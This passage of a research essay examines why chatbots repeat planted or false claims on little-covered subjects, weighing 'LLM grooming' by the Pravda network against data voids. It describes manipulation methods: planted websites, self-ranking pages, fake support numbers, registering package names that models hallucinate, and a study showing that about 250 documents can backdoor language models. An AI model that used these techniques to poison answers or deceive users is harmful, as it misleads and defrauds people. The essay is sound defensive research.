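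The word "appears" matters because the researchers inferred the purpose from the sites' volume and poor design. The most direct evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a different network, of 167 websites, so his remark shows that Russian propagandists had the idea but doesn't prove that Pravda's operators were acting on it.

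Claims from sites with few readers can still reach models through trusted sites such as Wikipedia, a standard source of training text. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages. A link to a Pravda site can hide that a claim came from a sanctioned outlet such as RT.

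### What NewsGuard measured

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, published the most widely cited test of whether the network affects chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

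NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025 and put each one to every chatbot in three ways, for a total of 450 answers. According to DW, a neutral question asked whether the claim was correct, a leading question assumed that it was, and a third request imitated someone who wanted text repeating it. For Fenwick, these might be "Is the Saltmarsh Reading Fund under investigation?", "Why is it under investigation?" and a request for a news story about the investigation. The chatbots gave the correct facts in less than half of their answers and declined to respond in the rest.

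The 33% combines three kinds of failure. A chatbot that writes a false news story on request wouldn't necessarily mislead someone who asked a sincere question. NewsGuard also asked only about falsehoods it had already identified, so the figure isn't an error rate for ordinary questions.

The audit is even weaker evidence of where the answers came from. Pravda sites copy claims that also appear elsewhere, so a chatbot could repeat one without having used a Pravda page. Links are better evidence. DFRLab found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers didn't mention the network's ties to Russia, although their cited sources included reports documenting them. Other researchers have disputed how much of the problem the network explains.

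NewsGuard had found almost the same rate a year earlier with a different set of falsehoods. It gave ten chatbots a total of 570 prompts about 19 false stories from Dougan's network. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the chatbots stated the falsehood outright 152 times and repeated it with a disclaimer 29 times, a combined 32% of prompts. They declined to respond 144 times.

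Later audits covered false claims in the news generally. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. During that year, developers gave chatbots access to the web and trained them to decline less often, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to both changes. According to The Decoder, Perplexity, which is built around web search, debunked every false claim tested in August 2024 but repeated almost half of those tested a year later.

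This fits the argument that search exposes models to planted content, although the rate also varies a lot from month to month. It was 28% in June 2025 and 20% in July, with new claims each time. The scores for individual chatbots are based on only 30 answers each, from three prompts for each of ten claims. Claude's error rate of 10% in August therefore represents three answers, and Gemini's 17% represents five.

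NewsGuard's scoring is also a poor fit for obscure subjects, because its headline "fail rate" counts refusals as well as false answers. A chatbot that truthfully says it has no reliable information fails, just as one that repeats a false claim does. For June 2025, NewsGuard reported a fail rate of 40%, of which 12 percentage points were refusals.

The same difficulty affects NewsGuard's comparison of seven languages, reported by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) in *AI Misinformation Monitor*. Fail rates were above 50% in Russian and Chinese and lower in English. Chatbots also produced more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, but the audit can't show whether this is because propagandists are more active in those languages or because there is less good reporting for a chatbot to find.

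### Local elections

A campaign in the United States shows more clearly how someone might choose gaps to fill. VisionHeight, an Israeli security company, found groups of fake local news sites, such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operation covered at least 14 states and 460 pages by mid-October, a few weeks before the midterm elections. The pages dealt with House races, judgeships, secretaries of state and local offices.

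Each state had five or six sites, which cited one another. Their pages barely resembled journalism. They repeated hundreds of times, in slightly different words, that a particular candidate was "the stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing, taxes or some other issue. Many news publishers block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, but these sites explicitly allowed them.

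The questions were narrow, even though the candidates may have been known. Many reporters may cover a House race without any of them writing about which candidate is better on housing. A planted page that answers that question has an advantage over a newspaper profile that leaves readers to judge for themselves. The circular citations make this worse, because a model may treat three sites that agree as three independent sources.

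VisionHeight didn't identify who was responsible, and the evidence that the pages changed answers is limited. VisionHeight mostly studied the AI answers in Google's search results, but it also confirmed that Perplexity had cited one of the sites, Tarheel State Report, as the first source for an answer. Nobody has shown that the sites changed a vote.

### Self-promotion

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed in February 2026 that a single person could do something similar. He had heard that companies were influencing chatbots by publishing articles about themselves. To test this, he wrote a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. He claimed to have eaten seven and a half hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which does not exist. The rest of the list included real journalists, who had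 given permission, and invented ones.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of its search results reproduced Germain's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Germain's test can't show whether Claude found the page and filtered it out as unreliable or never found it.

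The experiment had no comparison group, and its subject was an ideal gap to exploit. Hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, no honest page covered them, and a question on the subject would closely match the title of Germain's article. The experiment shows that one page can be enough when it has no competition, but not how a similar page would do against even the three thin pages about Fenwick. Controlled experiments are needed to test that.

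Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy Germain by publishing an article that named herself champion, but the chatbot still named him. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his claim had by then spread to several pages, including his BBC article, which repeated the ranking to say it was false. If he is right, the first person to fill a gap has an advantage, and debunking the claim can add to it. More hopefully, a handful of existing pages on a subject may be enough to stop a newcomer from changing the answer. One failed attempt is too little evidence to settle either point.

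The companies corrected the answers after the story became known. When Gizmodo asked later, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first listed well-known technology journalists as hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, ChatGPT described Germain's ranking as a misleading or humorous claim from a single source, and linked to it.

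The correction didn't cover Germain's second hoax, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for them, the AI Overview described a nonexistent Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland using hoops to direct traffic. Germain got the first false answer corrected by writing about it for the BBC, which most obscure people can't do.

Germain also found companies using the technique. In one of his examples, mentioned by Gizmodo, AI answers repeated a cannabis gummy brand's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects." Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and about companies that sell gold for retirement accounts drew on press releases from the businesses they recommended. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product in a category, linked about 44% of the time to an article in which a company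 ranked itself first.

Marketers call the wider practice generative engine optimization, which means writing or arranging web content so that AI-generated answers use or cite it. Much of it is harmless. If Fenwick rewrote her staff page to describe her career clearly, she would be doing it, and the donor would get a better answer. A self-published ranking is a problem because the chatbot presents an advertisement as a comparison.

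### Fraudulent phone numbers and shops

Fraudsters use the same approach to take money directly. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a campaign called Dark Sourcery that plants false customer service numbers. A traveler asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight and receives a number that seems to belong to the airline. The call center sounds professional and offers to handle the request, but charges far more than the airline would.

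The researchers built a system to detect these attacks. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the system had found active attacks against 374 well-known brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on social networks and on government and university websites, whose addresses make the content look trustworthy. AI systems continued to get the numbers from archived copies after the original posts were gone.

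These brands are all well known, but the fact a customer wants can still be obscure, such as the number for changing a booking from one airport on a Sunday. An airline may never have published a page that answers this question, so a planted post can match it better than anything on the official site. Frauds that exploit these gaps affect far more people than a smear against a small charity would.

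The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google said that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its program for rewarding people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. This variation makes such reports hard to investigate, since a company that checks a reported answer may get the correct number even though a customer got the wrong one.

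The count of 374 brands measures what fraudsters attempted, not how often chatbots gave out the false numbers or how many callers paid. In December 2025, Aurascape, a company that sells AI security products, had described a similar campaign against airline customers, which it believed was the first of its kind. Gizmodo reported that the planted numbers appeared in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

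A wrong phone number alone doesn't prove fraud. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found a high error rate in a test of ordinary customer service numbers. An investigator has to trace a false number to a planted page, or call it, before blaming a fraudster.

TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspicious messages and websites, found fraudulent shopping sites in AI answers, including clones of real shops. A small retailer is an easy target for cloning because few other pages give its real address to a chatbot.

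### Names that the model invents first

Models can also create gaps by inventing names that nobody has used yet. If the name is for a web address or a software package, someone can register it and wait for the model to send people to it.

Netcraft, an internet security company, tested this with web addresses in 2025. It asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands, using ordinary wording, as a user who had lost a bookmark might. The models named 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right company, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. A fraudster could take over some of those 28 and put a copy of the real login page there.

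The 28 domains are 29% of the total, but a user's risk of receiving one could be much lower. Netcraft counted each domain once, so a correct address that came up a hundred times had the same weight as a wrong one that came up once. Netcraft suggested that smaller institutions such as credit unions and regional banks are more exposed, because models have seen less text about them.

The evidence on software is more extensive. Programmers usually build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry. Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

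When a programmer tries to install an invented package, the installation normally just fails with an error message. But if somebody has published harmful code under that name, the installation succeeds and the code runs on the programmer's computer.

The danger depends on whether a model repeats the names it invents. If it gives the same invented name to everyone who asks a certain kind of question, someone who registers that name can reach all of them. If the model made up a new name every time, someone who registered one would probably never get a victim, because no other programmer would receive it.

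Spracklen and colleagues tested whether models repeat invented package names by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each prompt ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Many invented names therefore recur often enough for someone to exploit. This makes sense, since a name that was a plausible answer to a prompt is still plausible when the prompt is run again.

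These names resemble the strategic new terms that Golebiewski and boyd described, except that the model invents the term and directs people to it, so the manipulator only has to supply the content. The attack also depends entirely on the failure that the first view emphasizes, because the attacker would have nothing to register if the model replied "I don't know of a suitable package" instead of inventing one.

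### Planting text in training data

Manipulated search results can change when a site disappears or a developer blocks it. False text is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it, which is why the American Sunlight Project was particularly worried about training data.

Some propaganda has reached the collections that developers use for training text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds roughly two billion pages a month and supplies text for many models. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been added in one month, they would have made up only one in 50,000 of that month's pages, but they could still be a large part of the available text on a subject that few others have written about.

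A model may not have learned an article that is in the archive, because developers remove duplicates and filter out poor pages. DFRLab looked for signs of learning by giving a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B without chatbot training the opening of a known article, to see whether it would continue with the original text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the researchers tested older material.

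The model completed a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl had archived most pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, without their text because of how the sites were built.

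The model did learn from press releases on Glassbridge sites. Given the name of a company that had issued one, it could supply the phone number and web address from the announcement. This may be the study's most relevant result for obscure organizations, because it shows a model storing contact details that a company had published about itself. The numbers were apparently genuine, but nothing in the process checked them.

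DFRLab's test also can't show whether a model that recites an RT story would present its claims as true when someone asks about them. A model that continues the story from its first sentence might still debunk it in answer to a question.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor in a language model, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the phrase, while 100 did not work reliably.

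The number stayed about the same as the models grew, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This was surprising because many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a model trained on trillions of words.

DFRLab overstates the study's findings when it cites them as proof that a few hundred documents can compromise the answers of "very large" models. A model with 13 billion parameters is small beside the 405-billion-parameter one that DFRLab tested, and the backdoor didn't make any model state a false fact. The researchers also put their documents directly into the training text, whereas a real manipulator would have to get them past a developer's filters.

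Obscure names may still be vulnerable in a similar way. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training text, so no other documents competed with the planted ones, and very few would compete with planted text about someone like Fenwick. But a backdoor only has to link one fixed phrase to one crude response. To plant the claim that Fenwick is under investigation, the text would have to affect the model's answers to differently worded questions, and the effect would have to survive the later training that turns the model into a chatbot.

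Even 250 pages might not be enough. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM still got many questions about true facts wrong when thousands of documents supported the answer. If models learn false claims the same way as true ones, 250 articles about an investigation would have taught BLOOM the claim only some of the time. Somebody with a grudge against Fenwick would also have to wait for a developer to train a new model, while Germain's single page took effect through search within a day.

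## Third view: reliable text is missing

People who hold the third view think chatbots repeat bad sources mainly because nothing better exists, so they treat planted pages as a secondary problem. Even if nobody had planted the accusation against Fenwick's charity, a chatbot asked about her would have little information to use.

Google gave this explanation in May 2024, about two weeks after it released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Users were sharing absurd answers, including one to the search "How many rocks should I eat?" According to Google (2024), this was a "data void", because practically nobody had searched for this before and few pages seriously considered the question. One of the few pages that addressed it was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The AI Overview relied on that page and linked to it. As far as anyone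 knows, neither the satirist nor the company was trying to influence an AI system.

Scarcity doesn't explain all of the errors. Another AI Overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, advice that came from a discussion forum. There is plenty of reliable writing about pizza, so the system used a bad source when good ones were available. Google also has a commercial reason to blame the web for the errors.

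### Testing the explanation on the Pravda network

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) examined in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* whether scarcity also explains why chatbots cite Pravda sites. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question in English four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Each time, they also asked for an explanation and a list of links.

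Five questions came from NewsGuard's March 2025 report. Another three were broad questions on topics that major news organizations had covered thoroughly, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" The remaining five were based on stories that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as "Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia?"

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four did both. Of the other 30 answers that cited a Pravda site, none supported the claim, but ten presented it as a matter of conflicting reports. Only one warned that the Pravda site was known for disinformation.

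None of the broad questions produced a Pravda link. All 34 came from five pairings of a question with a chatbot:

| Question about | Type | Chatbot | Answers citing Pravda, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian defense official stealing $46 million | NewsGuard | Copilot | 8 |
| Azov fighters burning an effigy of Trump | NewsGuard | Grok-2 | 6 |
| US biological weapons laboratories in Armenia | Narrow | Copilot | 8 |
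| NATO facilities and officers in Odesa | Narrow | Copilot | 8 |
| The Pentagon supervising 13 such laboratories in Armenia | Narrow | Copilot | 4 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have linked to Pravda sites in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only in answers about obscure claims, so the researchers conclude that chatbots used these sites because nothing better was available.

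The study's 416 answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Copilot behaved identically in all eight runs of three questions, so the repeats add little. The study effectively compares 52 pairings of a chatbot with a question, and five of them produced Pravda links. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, although they faced the same gaps. Two of the five narrow questions produced no Pravda links from any chatbot. A shortage of good pages may be necessary for a Pravda citation, but how each company's system selects pages must matter too.

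Pravda links also account for few of the 21 false answers, since 17 had no such link. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out hallucination but think it unlikely, partly because several chatbots supported the same false claims. Such agreement is weak evidence when the only choices are yes and no, because two guessing chatbots will often give the same answer.

### NewsGuard's reply

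Alyukov and colleagues criticized NewsGuard's audit for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring scheme. They also objected that it used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and that it didn't separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In an Al Jazeera opinion article, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, they objected to the audit's leading and malicious prompts, which made up two-thirds of the total. Their own questions were all neutral, which probably explains part of the difference between NewsGuard's 33% and their 5%.

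NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers several of these points without naming the study. NewsGuard calls the leading and malicious prompts "a feature, not a bug" because some people do come to chatbots with an agenda. It says it has given researchers newer false claims and prompts on request. It argues that repeat tests produce different results because developers update their models and new reporting gives chatbots better sources to cite.

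The point about new reporting has some merit here, because NewsGuard had publicly identified its example claims as false about seven weeks before Alyukov and colleagues tested them, so the chatbots had at least one more reliable page to find. But the point also supports the third view, since it means answers improve when somebody publishes a correction.

NewsGuard's staff, like their critics, use the term "data voids". A commentary by its co-chief executive, Crovitz, is headlined *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly described the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, as a Russian atrocity, and that the problems arose with events that few outlets had covered. Sadeghi disagrees with Alyukov and colleagues about whether propagandists are exploiting the gaps deliberately.

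### Why narrow questions can't settle it

Someone who fills data voids on purpose would also get citations only on narrow questions, because on broad ones their pages would compete with Reuters and the BBC. The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found is therefore equally consistent with deliberate exploitation and accidental scarcity.

They acknowledge that a campaign could target particular gaps and that people can create data voids artificially. They doubt that Pravda does this, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that a network that wanted to exploit gaps would concentrate on neglected topics.

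This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but copying takes so little effort that a network can republish everything and fill some gaps without its operators knowing where they are. New gaps can also form on subjects the network already covers. According to Pulse Z, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz told the UK parliament that the network had begun to fill the space other outlets left as they reduced their coverage of Ukraine.

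Scarcity is also an odd explanation when the event is invented. Newspapers had nothing to report about Pentagon weapons laboratories in Armenia until somebody falsely claimed there were 13. Sadeghi describes a similar case from January 2025, when Russian state media announced that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. The name had previously led online only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. The people who invented the instructor created the subject and the data void together, and several chatbots then repeated the story.

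The gap in reliable text about Fenwick's career is different because it existed before anyone tried to exploit it and a reporter could have filled it with one phone call.

### Training, retrieval and intent

The argument over grooming conflates three claims: that false text entered a model's training data, that a search retrieved it, and that somebody planted it for models to find. Each can be true without the others. For example, a chatbot might retrieve a Pravda article that the publisher wrote to impress officials in Moscow rather than to influence models.

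The two sides don't always mean the same thing by "grooming". Sadeghi and Blachez accused the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, while Alyukov and colleagues define grooming in their test as getting text into training data. Links in an answer normally come from a search, so counting them reveals little about training. Alyukov and colleagues also did not control whether each chatbot searched, so their results don't show whether a particular answer came from a search or from training data.

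Switching search off would help to isolate stored knowledge, but models can also get answers right by guessing well. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots five-option questions about that day's BBC stories, which were published after the models' training data ended. The models in this comparison got 89–97% right with search on and still got 51–61% right with it off, although random guessing would give 20%. A model could also answer "yes" to a false claim it had never read. An unprompted detail that it couldn't have guessed, such as the name Jepp Hansen, would be much better evidence that the story was in its training data.

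A researcher can test retrieval by recording the pages a search returned, removing the suspect ones and asking again. The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates websites for disinformation risk, tried this on Anthropic's Claude in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). When it excluded 191 sites, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude still agreed with the false claim in 10 answers, compared with 13 without the exclusions. The sample is too small to show whether the exclusions changed how often Claude agreed. Other pages may have carried the same claims. Sadeghi noticed this in May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the stories from other sources.

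Evidence of intent has to come from outside the chatbot. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. Seventy-three of its hundred or so reports appeared within two days, all without bylines. A researcher found that an advertising firm had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The money and the burst of publication are good evidence that somebody planted the pages, whether or not any chatbot used them.

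Similar records could help show whether Pravda targets neglected subjects deliberately. If its articles on those subjects followed the daily output of state media, that would suggest indiscriminate copying, whereas clusters of articles on subjects that state media had ignored would suggest that someone was choosing the gaps. Researchers could also ask a chatbot the same question before and after the first false page appeared to see whether the page had changed the answer.

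### Tests on other questions and newer models

Later tests have used different questions and scoring rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the 5%. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, a category that includes official outlets and sites with hidden ties to the state. Only two links led to Pravda sites.

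*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also found about 130 disinformation sources among chatbots' citations on the war, and tied roughly three-quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Most of the sources the chatbots cited across all topics were credible.

In the ISD test, neutral questions led to Russian state sources 11% of the time, compared with 18% for questions with a pro-Russian slant and 24% for requests for material to support a pro-Russian position. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids may explain why some topics produced more of these sources than others. But NATO and the peace talks are among the most heavily reported subjects in Europe, so a general lack of coverage is unlikely to be the reason.

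The gap may instead be the kind that Golebiewski and boyd called a problematic query, since few reputable outlets have published articles answering "Why did NATO start the war in Ukraine?" ISD also counted citations rather than false statements, and an answer can properly cite a Russian ministry to explain Russia's position.

Newer chatbots do fairly well on false claims that have received some attention. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every story, so at least some reliable text existed on each one.

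GDI, by contrast, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly mentioned. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them, though many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

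One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from a flat "yes" to a statement that the available sources contained no evidence of the capture. Good information about such a place is hard to find partly because journalists rarely report that a village has not been captured.

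GDI's results are consistent with the third view, but the researchers had no comparison group of well-covered claims. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich tested the view more closely in a working paper described by NPR. Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. That finding supports both explanations, too much bad text and too little good text.

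According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the London think tank Demos warned that people were also placing false material on sites that look trustworthy so that web-searching models would accept it. A reader who sees such a site in the citations might conclude that reliable coverage exists. Demos had analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them.

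### Are the gaps worse in smaller languages?

If scarcity drives these errors, they should be more common in languages with less text online. ISD found little sign of this. Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. But all of ISD's languages have large national news industries, so its results are weak evidence about languages with small ones.

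Some evidence from smaller languages points the other way. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and attributes this to a shortage of reliable text. That is plausible for Gaelic, but the Nordic countries have strong newspapers, so their languages may instead lack articles about the particular claims.

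A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much propaganda a search returns. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, collected results from four search engines in January 2024 for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. Human coders judged that 36% of the pages in Russian supported the narrative, compared with 20% in English, 15% in Ukrainian, 10% in Polish and 8% in Hindi. Polish has far fewer speakers than English, but half the share of its results supported the narratives. A likely reason is that propagandists write far more in Russian and English than in Polish or Hindi, so some gaps stay empty instead of being filled with falsehoods.

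Tonneau and colleagues also found that a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream outlets carried such content too. Studies that count links to listed sites, including those by ISD and by Alyukov and colleagues, therefore probably miss some of the propaganda that chatbots draw on.

In languages where the state controls the press, there may be plenty of text but little disagreement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Pravda sites out of its training data. It notes that Russian-language pages on sensitive topics tend to carry a single official viewpoint because the law suppresses the alternatives. In a 2026 *Nature* study described by NPR, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that models answered questions about China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with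 little media freedom. A government that censors its press for domestic reasons also changes what models learn, even if nobody plants pages for them.

However, the language of the question doesn't determine the answer on its own. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared how Google's Gemma 3 and three versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users answered questions about ten contested wartime narratives. When the questions were in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. The study covered only four models, so it mainly shows that a model's target audience is a bad predictor of its answers.

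### When the text exists but the model misses it

Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots were less accurate in Hindi than in other languages, and missing text can't explain the gap. The six chatbots answered an average of 79% of questions correctly in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. Every question came from a BBC article in the same language, so a reliable answer was always on the web. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Across all languages, more than 70% of errors occurred because the search returned the wrong page or nothing relevant. This failure looks the same to the user as a data void, but commissioning more Hindi journalism would not fix it.

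Publishers can also put reliable text out of reach by using a file called robots.txt to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A site that blocks a crawler for training data may still allow one for search, so these figures don't measure how much reliable news is missing from answers. But if Fenwick's local newspaper blocked both kinds of crawler and then published a story clearing the charity, a chatbot might find the accusation but not that story.

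## Do models decline when they know too little?

When reliable text about Fenwick is missing or out of reach, a chatbot can still avoid misleading the donor by admitting how little it knows. According to the first view, it will often answer anyway. Researchers often test this prediction by asking chatbots about things that don't exist, because any description of them must be false, so nobody has to look up the right answer.

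### Invented terms and events

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 names of things that don't exist. About 36,900 of them resemble terms from medicine, science or law, and the rest resemble names of events, creative works or places.

A program made each term by replacing half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by combining "enteric" with "macromolecule". It made names for events by adding a less common word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

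The program then looked for each name in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% that appeared there. Jung and Gonen rechecked 2,260 of the remaining names. A model with web search judged that 4.6% of them existed, and 6.9% appeared in Dolma in slightly different wording. Excluding these names changed the results very little.

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models on the names, using the full test for six and parts of it for the rest. They asked whether a thing existed, what it was, when it happened or first appeared, and where. Another model judged whether each answer declined. Saying that the thing didn't exist, or that the user might have misspelled something, counted as declining. Anything else counted as a hallucination.

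The six models treated invented things as real in 16.2% of their answers about existence and 33.4% of their answers about meaning. Averaged over the four kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table gives hallucination rates for five models on a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
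|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2026, could usually tell that a term was invented when asked directly, but when asked what the term meant, it gave a meaning about two times in five. It did worse than the slightly older Gemini 3.5 Flash on every kind of question except the direct one.

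This gap matters because people seldom ask whether something exists. The donor would ask what the Saltmarsh Reading Fund does, and so would get the less reliable kind of answer.

Jung and Gonen suggest that models accept the user's assumption that the thing is real. That can't be the whole explanation, because "When did it first appear?" assumes existence at least as firmly as "What does it mean?", yet most of the models hallucinated less on dates. Jung and Gonen also suggest that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers. A model can also use the words in a name to make up a meaning, but not a date. If that is right, descriptive names are riskier than opaque ones. For example, given the name "Saltmarsh Reading Fund", a model could easily write about children's books in a coastal town.

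### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models didn't reliably decline to answer more often. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of hallucinated answers to questions about the location of an invented event or work was 33% for the smallest model, 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 43% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model made up meanings for 51% of the invented terms, almost twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter model, although the two come from different releases.

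Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of a small Gemma model, hallucinated about invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. But medical and legal versions of Mistral each did worse than the general model on invented terms from their own fields. A plausible reason is that a model trained on legal text has more material for making up a legal-sounding definition.

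Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, also found that size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declining about equally often. They collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some had no known answer, some contained a false premise, and others left out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.

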